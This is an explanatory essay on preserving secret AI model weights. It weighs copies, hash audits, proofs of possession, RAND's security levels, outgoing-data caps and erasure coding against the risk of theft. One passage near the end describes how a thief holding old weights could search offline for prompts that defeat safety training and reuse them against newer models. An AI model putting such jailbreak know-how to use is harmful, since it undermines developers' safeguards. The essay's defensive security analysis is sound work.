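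Comparing copies block by block could let someone who receives the votes recover the model's weights. A block of two 16-bit weights has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer could try them all until one gave the right hash, then repeat this for every block. A block of 4,096 bytes has far too many possible values for this to work, so an archive only needs to avoid very small blocks.

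Repairs are riskier because they send actual content. A LOCKSS peer therefore supplies a repair only to a peer that it has a record of agreeing with in an earlier poll, a rule that publishers needed for material they sell. Since the other peer must have had the right content to agree, the repair gives it nothing new. CLOCKSS demonstrated this with five test machines that first reached agreement on restricted material. One of them then lost several files and recovered them from the others.

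The rule carries over to weights with one exception. If an archive dismisses a custodian and wipes its copy, the other custodians' machines will still have a record that its copy matched theirs. A thief who took over the dismissed custodian's machine could then request the entire model as a "repair". Custodians would need to cancel the machine's entitlement to repairs when they removed its copy.

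The larger exposure comes from the full copies. This was hardly a new problem for libraries, because each had already bought access to the journals. A library that kept its own copy was preserving what its readers could already see, and most publishers found this less threatening than giving everything to an outside archive. Giuli and colleagues therefore did not try to minimise the number of copies, and wrote, "We trade extra replicas for fewer lawyers". An archive of private weights has no existing subscribers, and each full copy gives its custodian access that it didn't have before.

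LOCKSS peers also communicate over the internet, which gives thieves a way to reach them. Voting doesn't require a connection, though. Staff at an offline vault could type in a random number, have the machine hash it with the weights, and read out the 64-character result. This would only show whether two copies differed, but a second round with smaller sections would show where. The staff could then carry a replacement for the bad section into the vault without connecting the vault's machine to the internet.

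Polling would also prove less about weights than it does about journals. Libraries collect each article from the publisher separately, so when many of them have the same text, that text is probably what the publisher issued. Custodians of weights would presumably all get their copies from the developer. If the developer had made a mistake when exporting the file, every copy would contain it and the copies would still agree in every poll.

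### How long would a poll on 2 TB take?

Polling is slow by design, and a set of weights is far larger than the journals that LOCKSS was built for. In their simulations, Giuli and colleagues treated half a gigabyte as a large unit of content, and 2 TB is 4,000 times that. The amounts of computing work in the 2003 design are all multiples of the time it takes to hash the document once, so they are easy to scale up. At an illustrative speed of 1 GB per second, a custodian's machine would take 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, to read and hash 2 TB once.

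| Stage of a poll with 20 voters | Work, in hashes of the document | Time for the paper's 120-second document | Time for 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caller does the work for 20 invitations | 133.3 | 4.4 hours | 74 hours |
| Voters check the invitation and vote, all in parallel | 6.7 | 13 minutes | 3.7 hours |
| The caller checks 20 matching votes | 40 | 1.3 hours | 22 hours |
| Total | 180 | 6 hours | 100 hours |

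A poll would therefore take about four days. If each custodian called one poll every three months and voted in 20 others, its machine would be busy for about 170 hours a quarter, or 8% of the time. One machine could handle about a dozen models of this size. With an ordinary hard disk that reads 200 MB per second, a poll would take about three weeks, and the machine could handle only two models. The estimate is rough because Maniatis and colleagues measured work in memory accesses and assumed the whole document was already in memory. Reading 2 TB from storage could change the ratios.

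Most of the 100 hours is spent on work whose only purpose is to protect an open network from strangers. A closed group of five custodians could skip it. Each of the four voters would hash its copy once, and the caller would then hash its own copy four times, once with each voter's random numbers. At 1 GB per second, the whole poll would take less than three hours, so time is no obstacle to polling on weights.

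### Why a handful of custodians cannot vote like a thousand

The number of copies is a much harder limit. An archive needs at least 11 custodians to collect ten votes, including the one that calls the poll. It needs 21 to invite 20 voters, but with only 21, every custodian takes part in every poll, so the voters are not a random sample. The table uses the illustrative 5% chance of theft per custodian.

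| Full copies | What kind of poll they allow | Chance that at least one is stolen |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | four voters | 22.6% |
| 11 | ten voters, if all of them answer | 43.1% |
| 21 | 20 voters, with no others to choose from | 65.9% |
| 1,000 | random samples, as in the simulations | virtually 100% |

LOCKSS lets each network set its own quorum, so an archive could choose a smaller one. CLOCKSS might one day need a smaller quorum too. The Society for Scholarly Publishing's *How Does an Archive Guarantee “Forever”?* (2018) reported that four of the 12 CLOCKSS libraries had agreed to carry on if the CLOCKSS organisation ceased to exist. Each time one of those four called a poll, there would be only three others to vote.

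But a smaller quorum loses the protection that the simulations measured. An attacker who controls 300 of 1,000 peers has to wait for a poll that happens to sample enough of them, and each wrong guess may give him away. With five custodians, every poll includes all the others, so an attacker who controls three knows that he will cast three of the four votes in any poll that an honest custodian calls.

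The voting rule then has to be either very strict or quite weak. Under the 80% rule, all four votes must match, because three out of four is only 75%, so one faulty or dishonest custodian could set off an alarm in every poll the others called. If the rule allows one dissenter, the archive can tolerate a single bad custodian, but an attacker who controlled three custodians could make the two honest ones replace their good copies with his.

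Suppose each of the five custodians independently has a 5% chance of falling under the same attacker's control. The chance that the attacker gets at least three is about 0.12%, thousands of times the 0.00003% chance of losing all five copies independently. Automatic repair by majority vote would therefore add a way to lose the weights. An archive that could trust a reference hash would need only one sound copy to survive, and if the attacker controlled three custodians, it would keep the two honest copies.

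A small archive of weights has less need for automatic repair. A library may hold tens of thousands of journal-years, too many for its staff to investigate every damaged file. An archive with a dozen models can ask a person to look into each mismatch, and with five known custodians that person can phone the other four. Such an archive would do better to keep the regular polls and the fresh random numbers, treat any disagreement as an alarm, and let nobody overwrite a copy until people at several custodians have approved the repair.

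That person would still have to decide which copy was right. Two custodians who disagree would be tied, and if there are three, the two who agree might both have received the same bad repair. Voting among so few copies can reveal a problem, but the custodians need evidence from outside the copies to settle which one is correct.

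## Can one copy be checked without the others?

A custodian can check one copy without the others if the developer hashed the weights at deposit and the archive still has a reference hash it can trust. The hash is only a few dozen characters long, and comparing the copy against it reveals damage. Repairing the damage takes the missing data, which must come from another copy or from spare data kept with the file. LOCKSS relies on other copies for both detection and repair. An archive of weights can use hashes for detection, and then it needs extra full copies only for repair.

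### What a trusted hash is worth

LOCKSS compares copies by voting partly because the libraries had no signed record of what each publisher had released. Giuli and colleagues explain that asking publishers for digital signatures made them reluctant to permit preservation at all. This problem is easier for a weight archive, because the developer can hash the weights before handing them over, and a plain hash, unlike a signature, requires no secret key.

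Suppose the illustrative 5% chance of losing a copy in the running example is instead the chance that an attacker alters it, and he makes the same change to every copy he reaches. The archive then needs only one unaltered copy if it has a trusted hash, but a majority of unaltered copies if it relies on a vote.

| Full copies | Failure with a trusted hash | Failure with a majority vote | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
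| 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.725% | 14.3% |
| 5 | about 0.00003% | 0.116% | 22.6% |

Three copies with a hash are about one-ninth as likely to fail as five copies with a vote, and the chance of theft is 8 percentage points lower. A hash helps less if the damage is random, because damaged copies then differ from each other and any two sound copies can be identified by their match. But five copies without a hash would still fail about 0.003% of the time, roughly a hundred times as often as five copies with a hash.

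SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 32-byte hash, usually written as 64 characters. An archive could print this hash in a newspaper without revealing the weights. It would give a thief one small advantage, because he could use it to prove to a buyer that a stolen file was genuine. To prevent this, the developer could hash the weights together with a long random number and give that number only to the custodians.

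Anyone who can replace the reference hash can hide tampering, which is why the LOCKSS designers object to keeping all the hashes in one central store. The objection is much weaker if a hundred independent institutions have each printed the same 64-character hash, provided that no insider can change every printed copy. Giuli and colleagues also caution that such a safeguard can fail without warning, and they would keep mutual audits as a fallback. Custodians who hold full copies can audit each other at little extra cost.

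Hash functions can also become insecure over time. Smith, Tabassum and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Archival is Hard... Really Hard*, list MD5, an older hash function, among the once-trusted schemes that researchers later broke. Researchers can now make two different files with the same MD5 hash, so a dishonest depositor could prepare a substitute in advance. Forging a match for somebody else's existing file is much harder. An archive can guard against both by recording hashes from two unrelated functions and adding a newer one while the old ones are still secure. Adding a hash would be slow for a very large archive. Smith and colleagues calculate that just reading the 80 petabytes at Oak Ridge National Laboratory would take 6.75 months, compared with 33 minutes for a 2 TB set of weights.

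The developer should compute the hash before sending the weights anywhere. *Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems*, by Rosenthal, Robertson and colleagues, cites a study of network traffic in which the standard checksum missed errors in one packet in every 16 million to 10 billion. Sending 2 TB takes about 1.4 billion packets, so at the higher rate about 85 could arrive damaged. Modern encrypted connections catch such errors, but a hash made at the source can also catch errors introduced by the disks and software at each end. Like a vote among copies, a hash can't reveal a faulty export, so somebody should load the file and run the model before hashing it.

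### How a hash tree locates damage

With a single hash of the whole file, a custodian can detect a change but can't tell where in the 2 TB it is. A hash tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle patented in 1979, also lets the custodian locate the change. The developer hashes each block of the file, then hashes the block hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left.

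In a toy version, four blocks contain the numbers 12, 45, 31 and 8. A block's hash is the last two digits of its number times 37. Two hashes are combined by adding three times the left one to seven times the right one and keeping the last two digits. (With a real hash function, it is far harder to find different data that produce the same hash.) Years later, the third block has decayed from 31 to 30.

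| Part of the tree | Hash at deposit | Hash at audit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 52 | 75 | damage somewhere |
| Blocks 1 and 2 | 87 | 87 | sound |
| Blocks 3 and 4 | 13 | 02 | damage here |
| Block 3 | 47 | 10 | damaged |
| Block 4 | 96 | 96 | sound |

The auditor starts at the root and follows the mismatches down. Each level halves the number of blocks left to search, so finding one bad block among the 488 million in a 2 TB set takes 29 steps below the root.

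The archive has to protect only the root. The full tree would be about 31 GB with 32-byte hashes. Each custodian can store it beside the weights, because anyone can recompute the upper levels and check whether they produce the trusted root.

The tree also makes repairs safer. If another custodian sends a replacement for block 3, the recipient hashes it to get 47, combines that with 96 to get 13, and combines 87 with 13 to get 52, the trusted root. The replacement is therefore correct even if the sender is untrustworthy. The sender has to send only 4,096 bytes of the weights instead of a full copy.

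But the tree doesn't save any reading during a full audit. Stored hashes stay the same when the blocks beneath them decay, so the machine must reread all 2 TB to detect any damage.

### Proving possession to an auditor without a copy

A custodian who has lost the weights could keep the 64 characters of the reference hash and report them at every audit. LOCKSS prevents this by using fresh random numbers, but the peer that calls a poll needs its own copy to work out the right answer. If every auditor of private weights needed a copy, each copy would be another target for thieves.

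*PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) describes a simple way to check one copy without the others. Before deposit, the owner picks a random secret key, hashes the key and the weights together, and stores the key and the result. At the audit, the owner reveals the key, and the custodian has to return the same result. It can do so only by hashing the weights, since it has never seen the key. Each key works once, so the owner prepares one for every future audit.

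Juels and Kaliski look for an alternative to keyed hashes because the owner has to store a hash for every check and the custodian has to read the whole file each time. Both are small burdens for one model. Monthly audits for 30 years need 360 keys and hashes, which take up about 23 kilobytes. Preparing them would take 200 hours of hashing at 1 GB per second, or a few hours on a server that computes many at once. The auditor must keep the unused keys secret, or a dishonest custodian could compute all the hashes in advance and delete the weights.

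Two more elaborate methods let the custodian read only a small part of the file. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues proposed the first in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (2007).

1. The owner computes a tag for each block from its contents, its position and a secret key, then gives the custodian the file and the tags.
2. The auditor sends a short challenge that selects a random set of blocks and a random multiplier for each.
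3. The custodian reads those blocks and their tags and combines them into a short reply.
4. The auditor uses the secret key to check the reply, without seeing any block.

The method treats each block as a large number, *bᵢ*. Its tag is

Tᵢ = (hᵢ · g^bᵢ)^d mod N

where *N* and *g* are public, *d* is secret, and *hᵢ* is a hash of a secret value and the block's position. Multiplying tags together adds up the blocks in the exponent, so the custodian can fold hundreds of tags into one number. The auditor reverses the exponent *d* with a matching secret, divides out the *hᵢ*, and is left with *g^M*, where *M* is the sum of the chosen blocks, each times its multiplier. The challenge also included *g^s*, for a fresh number *s* that only the auditor knows. The custodian has to return a hash of *(g^s)^M*, which it can't compute without the blocks. The auditor raises *g^M* to the power *s*, hashes the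 result and compares.

In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, a longer version of the paper, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues give an example with a 4 GB file, where the challenge is 168 bytes and the reply is 148 bytes. The tags take up 128 MB, so tags for 2 TB would need about 62 GB.

Some versions are unsafe for private weights. In one that lets anybody audit, the custodian returns *M* itself. An auditor who challenged the same 460 blocks 460 times, with different multipliers, would have enough equations to solve for every block. The simplest scheme in *Robust Remote Data Checking* (Curtmola, Khan and Burns, 2008) leaks even more, since the auditor fetches randomly chosen blocks along with an authentication code for each.

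Juels and Kaliski's own method, a proof of retrievability, hides test values among the data.

1. The owner adds redundant blocks, so that a limited number of damaged ones can be rebuilt from the rest.
2. The owner encrypts the file and adds "sentinels", random-looking blocks that the owner can regenerate from a secret key.
3. The owner shuffles all the blocks into a secret order and gives them to the custodian.
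4. At an audit, the owner asks for the blocks at certain positions, all of which hold sentinels, and checks their values.

The custodian can't tell sentinels, the check values hidden in the file, from encrypted data, so a custodian who has lost a fifth of the file has probably lost about a fifth of the sentinels too. In Juels and Kaliski's example, a 2 GB file grows by about 15%, including a million sentinels, enough for 1,000 audits of 1,000 sentinels each. If half a percent of the blocks are bad, each audit has at least a 71.3% chance of revealing it, and 12 audits would all miss it less than once in a million. Those figures allow for a devious custodian who sometimes returns a block correctly and sometimes doesn't. If the blocks are simply gone, one audit finds the damage 99.3% of the time. The owner does have a new secret to keep, because the returned file can't be read without the key.

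None of these methods proves that a custodian will hand the weights back when asked, or that it hasn't given a thief a copy. Two custodians could also pass the checks with only one copy between them if one forwarded its challenges to the other. The owner could make that harder by encrypting each copy differently.

### Why 460 checks can find 1% damage but miss one bad block

If a fraction *x* of the blocks is damaged, the chance that *c* random checks all miss the damage is about (1 − *x*)*ᶜ*. With 1% damage and 460 checks, this is 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or just under 1%, so the checks find the damage more than 99% of the time. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the file, so the custodian reads only about 1.9 MB of a 2 TB file.

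| Damaged blocks in a 2 TB set | Checks for a 99% chance of finding damage | Data read |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million (1%) | 460 | 1.9 MB |
| 49,000 (0.01%) | 46,000 | 190 MB |
| 1,000 | 2.2 million | 9 GB |
| 1 | 483 million | 1.98 TB |

If only one block is bad, 460 checks have less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Sampling works best against a storage company that secretly deletes much of a customer's data to resell the space, a danger Ateniese and colleagues had in mind. A single bad block could ruin a model, even though it saves nobody any money.

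Redundancy inside the file can close this gap. Curtmola and colleagues combine it with sampling so that any damage too large to repair is almost certain to be detected. In one of Ateniese and colleagues' examples, every 128 blocks get 12 extra ones, and any 128 of the 140 can rebuild the group. The auditor checks 1,137 of the file's 140,000 blocks. In their simulations, an attacker had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing permanent damage without being caught, however many blocks he deleted. A 2 TB set has far more groups that could fail, but by a rough calculation the attacker's chance is still below one in a million.

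The attacker mustn't know which blocks belong together, or he could delete 13 from one group and leave everything else intact. Ateniese and colleagues therefore assign blocks to groups in a secret order, and shuffle and encrypt the extra blocks.

For weights, this would add about 190 GB to each copy. An archive would then not need another custodian's help with every bad sector, though it couldn't use the extra data to replace a copy that had burned. A custodian that can spare 33 minutes should still read everything, because a full check against the hash tree finds even a single bad block.

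### Auditing an offline copy means opening the vault

Removable media in a vault are harder to attack than disks on a network, as Smith and colleagues point out. But checking them means loading them into a machine, and a dishonest employee or a compromised device could copy the weights while they are being read. If the media are never checked, damage can go unnoticed. LOCKSS's principles criticise dark archives whose contents become available only in an emergency, and hold that routine reading is the only way to ensure that data remain intact.

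The right interval between audits depends on how reliable the media are and how risky each opening is. Suppose three custodians each keep an offline copy for 30 years, audit at the same times, and repair any damage immediately. Suppose also, for illustration, that each opening carries a 0.1% chance of theft. The table compares copies that each have the usual 5% chance of failing over the 30 years with copies that each have a 50% chance.

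| Audits of each copy | Loss, 5% copies | Loss, 50% copies | Added chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8,000 | 12.5% | none |
| Every ten years | 1 in 68,000 | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| Every year | 1 in 6.7 million | 0.04% | 8.6% |
| Every month | about 1 in a billion | 0.0003% | 66% |

If the copies are as reliable as the archive hopes, even an audit every ten years raises the risk of theft far more than it lowers the risk of loss. If they are much less reliable, annual audits prevent a likely loss. An archive that never reads its media can't know which case applies, and a bad batch of tapes could spoil all three copies at once.

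Rosenthal and colleagues ask for audits often enough to keep the chance of failure acceptable, so each archive has to choose its own interval. The three-month interval typical of LOCKSS suits machines that are always online, where nobody has to open a vault for an audit. For offline weights, reading one of the three copies each year in rotation would be a sensible start. That means 30 openings in 30 years instead of 90, and about a 3% added chance of theft on the same assumptions. If the first few readings showed no damage, the custodians could wait longer between them.

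They can also make each opening safer. The machine that reads the tape can stay in the vault permanently, with no network connection and no way to attach another drive, and show only whether the hash matches. Two people can watch each other while it runs. Each check also tests the tape drive, which must work if the archive ever has to recover the weights.

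## Why do security specialists want few copies of frontier weights?

Security specialists want few copies because a thief needs only one and can target the least protected. The most detailed version of this advice is in *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024). The report sets out what it would take to protect the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, from thieves ranging from amateurs to the strongest states. One of its basic recommendations is to centralise all copies on "a limited number of access-controlled and monitored systems".

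### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. These range from ordinary hacking and stolen passwords to bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real targets.

One of the 38 attack vectors in RAND's report is finding an extra copy that nobody has secured properly. Attackers reached Uber's user data this way, through backups in a less secure system. A thief stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop, which held copies of records on 17.5 million people. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee lost an unencrypted USB stick containing details of the airport's security patrols. RAND also worries about copies that nobody remembers making, such as files left over from training.

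RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each includes the measures of the levels below it and should stop a stronger class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Where the weights may be | Other rules on copies and storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | "primarily (but not necessarily exclusively)" in standard cloud data centres | encryption and a log of who opened the weights |
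| SL2 | professional hackers making a moderate effort | "exclusively on servers, not on local devices" | the company blocks or hunts down copies that break the rules |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders | "a small number of centrally managed locations" | staff cannot make extra copies, and the machines do nothing less secure |
| SL4 | most operations by leading state hackers | "only in protected setups that are physically separate from the external world" | hardware limits how fast data can leave |
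| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the strongest states | "an isolated environment" | an offline network, or a sealed device that runs the model but cannot output its weights |

None of the levels sets a maximum number of copies. SL2 still allows researchers to have copies that nobody tracks, as long as each one meets the same rules. At SL3, several people, including a senior executive, have to approve every new full copy, and RAND would let no more than 20 people make one. At SL4, a company can have several protected setups with a copy in each. RAND does require every copy to have the full protection of its level, which becomes so burdensome at the higher levels that few organisations could maintain many copies.

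RAND's study covers theft and explicitly excludes the integrity and availability of models. At SL5, nobody may keep a spare way to recover a lost key, so losing the key means "those data are lost forever". That rule makes sense for a company that can train another model, but an archive exists to prevent such losses. RAND's advice is a good guide to the risk of theft, but it can't settle the number of copies by itself, because an archive also has to consider the risk of loss.

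The evidence behind it is also expert judgment, since nobody has published theft rates for weights. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about defence against states. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024.

### What one more copy adds

A second site has its own guards, administrators, machines, contractors and building, and a thief can target any of them. RAND asked its experts how likely each kind of attack was to bring a thief closer to the weights at an average technology company with basic security. They put the chance that bribery would do so at 60% to 80% for the most capable criminals and above 80% for the strongest states. An archive should be more secure than an average company, but each new custodian still adds people a thief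 could bribe or threaten.

Attackers can also get in through suppliers. The hackers who robbed the American retailer Target first broke into the company that maintained its heating and air conditioning. At SL3, RAND therefore wants a company to check all of its suppliers, including its air-conditioning contractors. Two archive sites in different cities will probably use different maintenance firms, so the archive has twice as many to check.

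Keeping a copy abroad also exposes it to another government. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against organisations operating there.

The combined risk of theft is worst when the sites are unequally secure. Suppose two custodians each have a 1% chance of theft and a third has a 10% chance.

| Change to the archive | Chance that somebody steals a copy |
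|---|---|
| None | 11.8% |
| Halve the risk at both strong sites | 10.9% |
| Halve the risk at the weak site | 6.9% |
| Drop the weak site | 2.0% |

If each copy has the usual 5% chance of being lost, dropping the weak site would raise the chance of losing all the copies from 0.0125% to 0.25%, but it would cut the risk of theft by nearly ten percentage points. Using a custodian with poor security therefore makes sense only if the archive cares far more about loss than theft.

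Security also makes it harder to keep copies independent enough that a single cause can't destroy them all. At SL4, RAND recommends that the developer audit the code in all of its hardware and have a security team of about 100 people. Three fully independent custodians would need three such teams and three rounds of audits. If they save money by sharing a team and buying identical machines, the team's mistakes or a dishonest member could affect every copy. For private weights, two fully independent sites may be worth more than four run by one contractor.

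### Developers' standards in 2026

Two years later, RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), on how developers could protect the techniques and know-how behind their models. It concludes that know-how is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A company can confine weights to a few servers, which rules out whole categories of attack on laptops and phones. The study therefore keeps the earlier levels for weights and adds further measures for know-how.

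The risk of theft also affects what an archive should store. A careful archivist would keep both the weights and the software that runs them. But that software may contain a developer's private methods, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief could apply a stolen method to many later models. An archive might reduce this exposure by storing a plain program that runs the model correctly but slowly, without the developer's methods for running it efficiently. The weights alone can still reveal some of the methods used to make them.

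In May 2025, Anthropic described how it had put its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard into effect. The numbering is separate from RAND's. The company restricts where weights can be stored. An employee who needs access has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Anthropic has also begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that contain weights, though it called this control preliminary and experimental. These measures were among more than 100 new controls.

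The ASL-3 standard is meant to protect the weights from most attackers, including criminal gangs and corporate spies. It doesn't cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as those who have or can request access to systems that process weights. A custodian's staff would fit that definition when they ran an audit, so an archive that only met the standard would have no assurance against its own auditors. RAND's SL3 is stricter here because it's meant to stop insiders too.

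Anthropic requires partners that run its models on their own systems to have equivalent controls, including access approvals, audit logs and protection against insiders. It would presumably require at least as much of an outside archive. Many libraries and universities that could look after a journal would not meet these requirements.

In February 2026, Anthropic made a major change to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the new version, 3.0, turned some earlier commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. But Anthropic still promises to meet at least the ASL-3 standard of protection for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

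### How a limit on outgoing data works, and what it blocks

A model's weights take up far more data than text does. A connection of 10 megabits per second can carry more than a million characters of text each second, but would need about 18.5 days to send 2 TB of weights (16 trillion bits). If a developer caps all outgoing traffic at that speed, a thief who has taken over the machines still needs weeks to copy the weights out, and somebody may notice the constantly busy connection in that time.

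A thief doesn't need all 2 TB. RAND notes that models still work reasonably well when each weight is cut to 4 bits, which would shrink a 16-bit set from 2 TB to 500 GB. Sending that out at 10 megabits per second would take 4.6 days. In a model made of many experts, perhaps a quarter of the weights would be enough to be dangerous, and at 4 bits each those could be sent out in 28 hours. RAND therefore advises that when developers set a limit, they treat a model as at least ten times smaller than it is.

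Its own suggested limits are much tighter than 10 megabits per second.

| Limit on outgoing data | Average speed for a 2 TB set | Time to take all 2 TB | Time to take a 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 10,000 kilobits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 50 GB a month (SL5, offline network) | about 150 kilobits per second | 40 months | 10 months |
| 5% of the weights a year (SL4 example) | about 25 kilobits per second | 20 years | 5 years |
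| 1% of the weights a year (SL3 example) | about 5 kilobits per second | 100 years | 25 years |

The levels are out of order because the SL5 limit is a fixed amount, whatever the size of the model. At SL5 several people must also approve everything that leaves. The SL3 limit covers only one of several permitted ways of working with the weights, while the SL4 limit covers every connection.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these caps. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to that work. The concern about legitimate work has little force for an archive. Researchers may need to pull large amounts of data out of a model they are studying, but an archived model mostly stays in storage.

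The caps slow copying and repair, because a custodian sending missing data to another uses the same outgoing channel as a thief would. At the SL4 limit, sending a replacement for one bad block of 4,096 bytes would take just over a second. Replacing 1% of the weights would take about ten weeks, and sending a whole copy would take 20 years. Custodians could therefore exchange hashes and repair scattered damage under the cap, but they couldn't replace a whole copy destroyed in a fire.

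To replace a lost copy, somebody has to carry a drive. This is safer than keeping a fast connection for emergencies, which a thief could use at any time. Deliveries should rarely be needed. In the running example, where each of three custodians has a 5% chance of losing its copy, the chance of needing even one replacement over the archive's life is about 14%. The archive can therefore make each delivery slow and awkward, with an encrypted drive, two couriers and approval from several people. A LOCKSS-style system that repairs whole copies automatically would have to give up either the automation or the cap on data transfer.

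### Archived copies and deployed copies

While customers are using a model, its archive copies add fairly little to the risk of theft. The developer has to load the weights onto many servers to answer requests, and those servers must ultimately connect to the internet. Three of the 38 attacks RAND identifies depend on sending questions to a working model, so they can't be used against a drive on a shelf. These attacks are tricking the model into running harmful code, working out its weights from its answers, and training an imitation on those answers.

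The balance changes when a model is retired. Suppose, again for illustration, that a model in service has a 5% chance of being stolen each year, and that three archive copies each have a 5% chance of being stolen, spread evenly over 30 years.

| Period | Yearly chance of theft without the archive | Yearly chance with the archive |
|---|---|---|
| In service | 5% | 5.5% |
| Retired | 0% | 0.5% |

The archive's own risk is the same in both rows. During service it's a tenth of the risk from the servers, and after retirement it's the only risk left. Over the full 30 years, it adds up to the 14.3% chance of theft for three copies.

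The zero in the table assumes that the developer has wiped every copy outside the archive. To do that, the developer has to find the weights on production servers, on researchers' machines, in cloud backups and among the intermediate versions saved during training. Any copy it misses could be stolen, however well the archive's three copies are protected. An inventory of copies at retirement would probably improve secrecy more than stronger physical security at the archive. A retired model that some users can still access, such as Claude Opus 3, also remains exposed on servers.

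Security may also weaken after a model is retired. A developer has strong commercial reasons to protect its best model, but may lose interest in one that earns nothing. RAND adds that capable intruders often go unnoticed for years. If a thief copied an archived model, there would be no customers to report odd behaviour and perhaps nobody reading the logs. An archive that must keep weights secret for decades needs security funding that doesn't depend on the model's sales.

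### How long must old weights stay secret?

Secrecy usually becomes less valuable as a model ages. RAND sees no point in guarding particular copies once the developer has published the weights. Secrecy also loses most of its value once somebody else publishes an equally capable model, and the best open-weight models have tended to trail the best closed ones by months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models matched leading private American models on several tests but took about a tenth of the computing power to train.

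Training an equivalent model also becomes cheaper than stealing the old one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. If the trend continued, matching a model that cost this much would take only about $1.2 million of computing after four years, and about $2,400 after ten. The last figure is too low to take literally, since trends rarely last so long and a developer also needs data and skilled staff. Even so, few thieves would mount an expensive raid on a vault for a ten-year-old general-purpose model.

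But there are three reasons to keep guarding some old weights.

The most obvious reason is that a model's ability to do harm doesn't shrink when better models appear. If it can help somebody make a biological weapon now, it will still be able to in 20 years. Stealing it then would add little if an open-weight model could give the same help. But developers of open-weight models might deliberately leave out dangerous knowledge, so an open model with the same general test scores might not be an adequate substitute. An archivist should compare the two on the specific danger, not on their overall rankings.

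Weights that looked harmless at deposit could also become more capable after a theft, because people find better ways to draw out what a model can do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that training a finished model further, or giving it better tools and instructions, can greatly improve its performance at little cost. This risk matters mainly for a model with an ability that others lack, because most of the same methods would also improve open-weight models, which anybody can already download.

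The third reason is that an old model may help people attack its successors. An attacker who has the weights can search for prompts that defeat the model's safety training, with no limit on attempts and no monitoring. He can then try the successful prompts on the developer's current model, which may share some of the old model's data and training methods. An equally capable model from another company would probably be less useful for this, so open-weight rivals don't remove the danger. The danger should fade as the developer changes its methods, but it's unclear how many generations that takes.

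These reasons suggest that some weights need to stay secret much longer than others. A mediocre model with no close descendants may need protection for only a few years, while one with a rare and dangerous skill may need it for as long as the model exists. A thief who takes an encrypted copy can also keep it until somebody breaks the cipher.

The number of copies an archive can keep at a given risk of theft depends heavily on how long it keeps them. If each copy's 5% risk of theft is spread evenly over 30 years, three copies held for ten years have a combined 5% chance of theft, the same as one copy held for 30. An archive could therefore start with two or three closely guarded copies and add others when the weights are no longer sensitive. With two copies, the chance of theft in the first ten years would be 3.4%, and the chance of losing both would be about 0.03%, even without repairs.

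Somebody would have to decide when to add the extra copies, and the decision would be hard to reverse. It would be safest to test the old model on an isolated machine, using the best methods then available, and compare it with the open-weight models of that time. Setting a date at deposit would be simpler, but nobody can know at that point what the model will turn out to be able to do.

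## Can erasure coding give durability with fewer full copies?

Even if an archive keeps only two or three closely guarded copies, a thief could take the whole model by robbing one site. Erasure coding avoids this by cutting the file into fragments and computing extra fragments from them, so that the file can be rebuilt from any large enough group of fragments. No site has a full copy, and the archive can lose several sites without losing the weights. But a thief may be able to read a stolen fragment, and coding needs more custodians than plain copying to be equally durable.

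### How fragments rebuild a missing one

Suppose a model's weights are only the eight bits 10110110. The first custodian gets the first half and the second gets the other half. The third gets a parity fragment, which has a 1 wherever the two halves differ and a 0 wherever they match.

| Custodian | Fragment |
|---|---|
| First | 1011 |
| Second | 0110 |
| Third (parity) | 1101 |

If the second custodian's site burns down, the archive applies the same rule to the two fragments it still has. Comparing 1011 with 1101 gives 0110, the missing half. For a 2 TB set of weights, each fragment would be 1 TB and the archive would store 3 TB in all. Two full copies would also survive the loss of any one site, but would take up 4 TB.

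This is a 2-of-3 code. Reed-Solomon codes, the best-known family, work for any threshold *k* and any number of fragments *n* by treating the data as points on a curve. To make a 2-of-5 code from the numbers 3 and 5, the archive plots them at positions 1 and 2 and draws a straight line through them. The line reaches 7, 9 and 11 at positions 3, 4 and 5, and the archive stores these numbers in the extra fragments. Any two points determine the line, so the archive can recover 3 and 5 from the 9 and the 11 alone. With a threshold of three, the curve is a parabola. Real codes repeat this along the whole file and use finite arithmetic, so the results never need more bits than the data.

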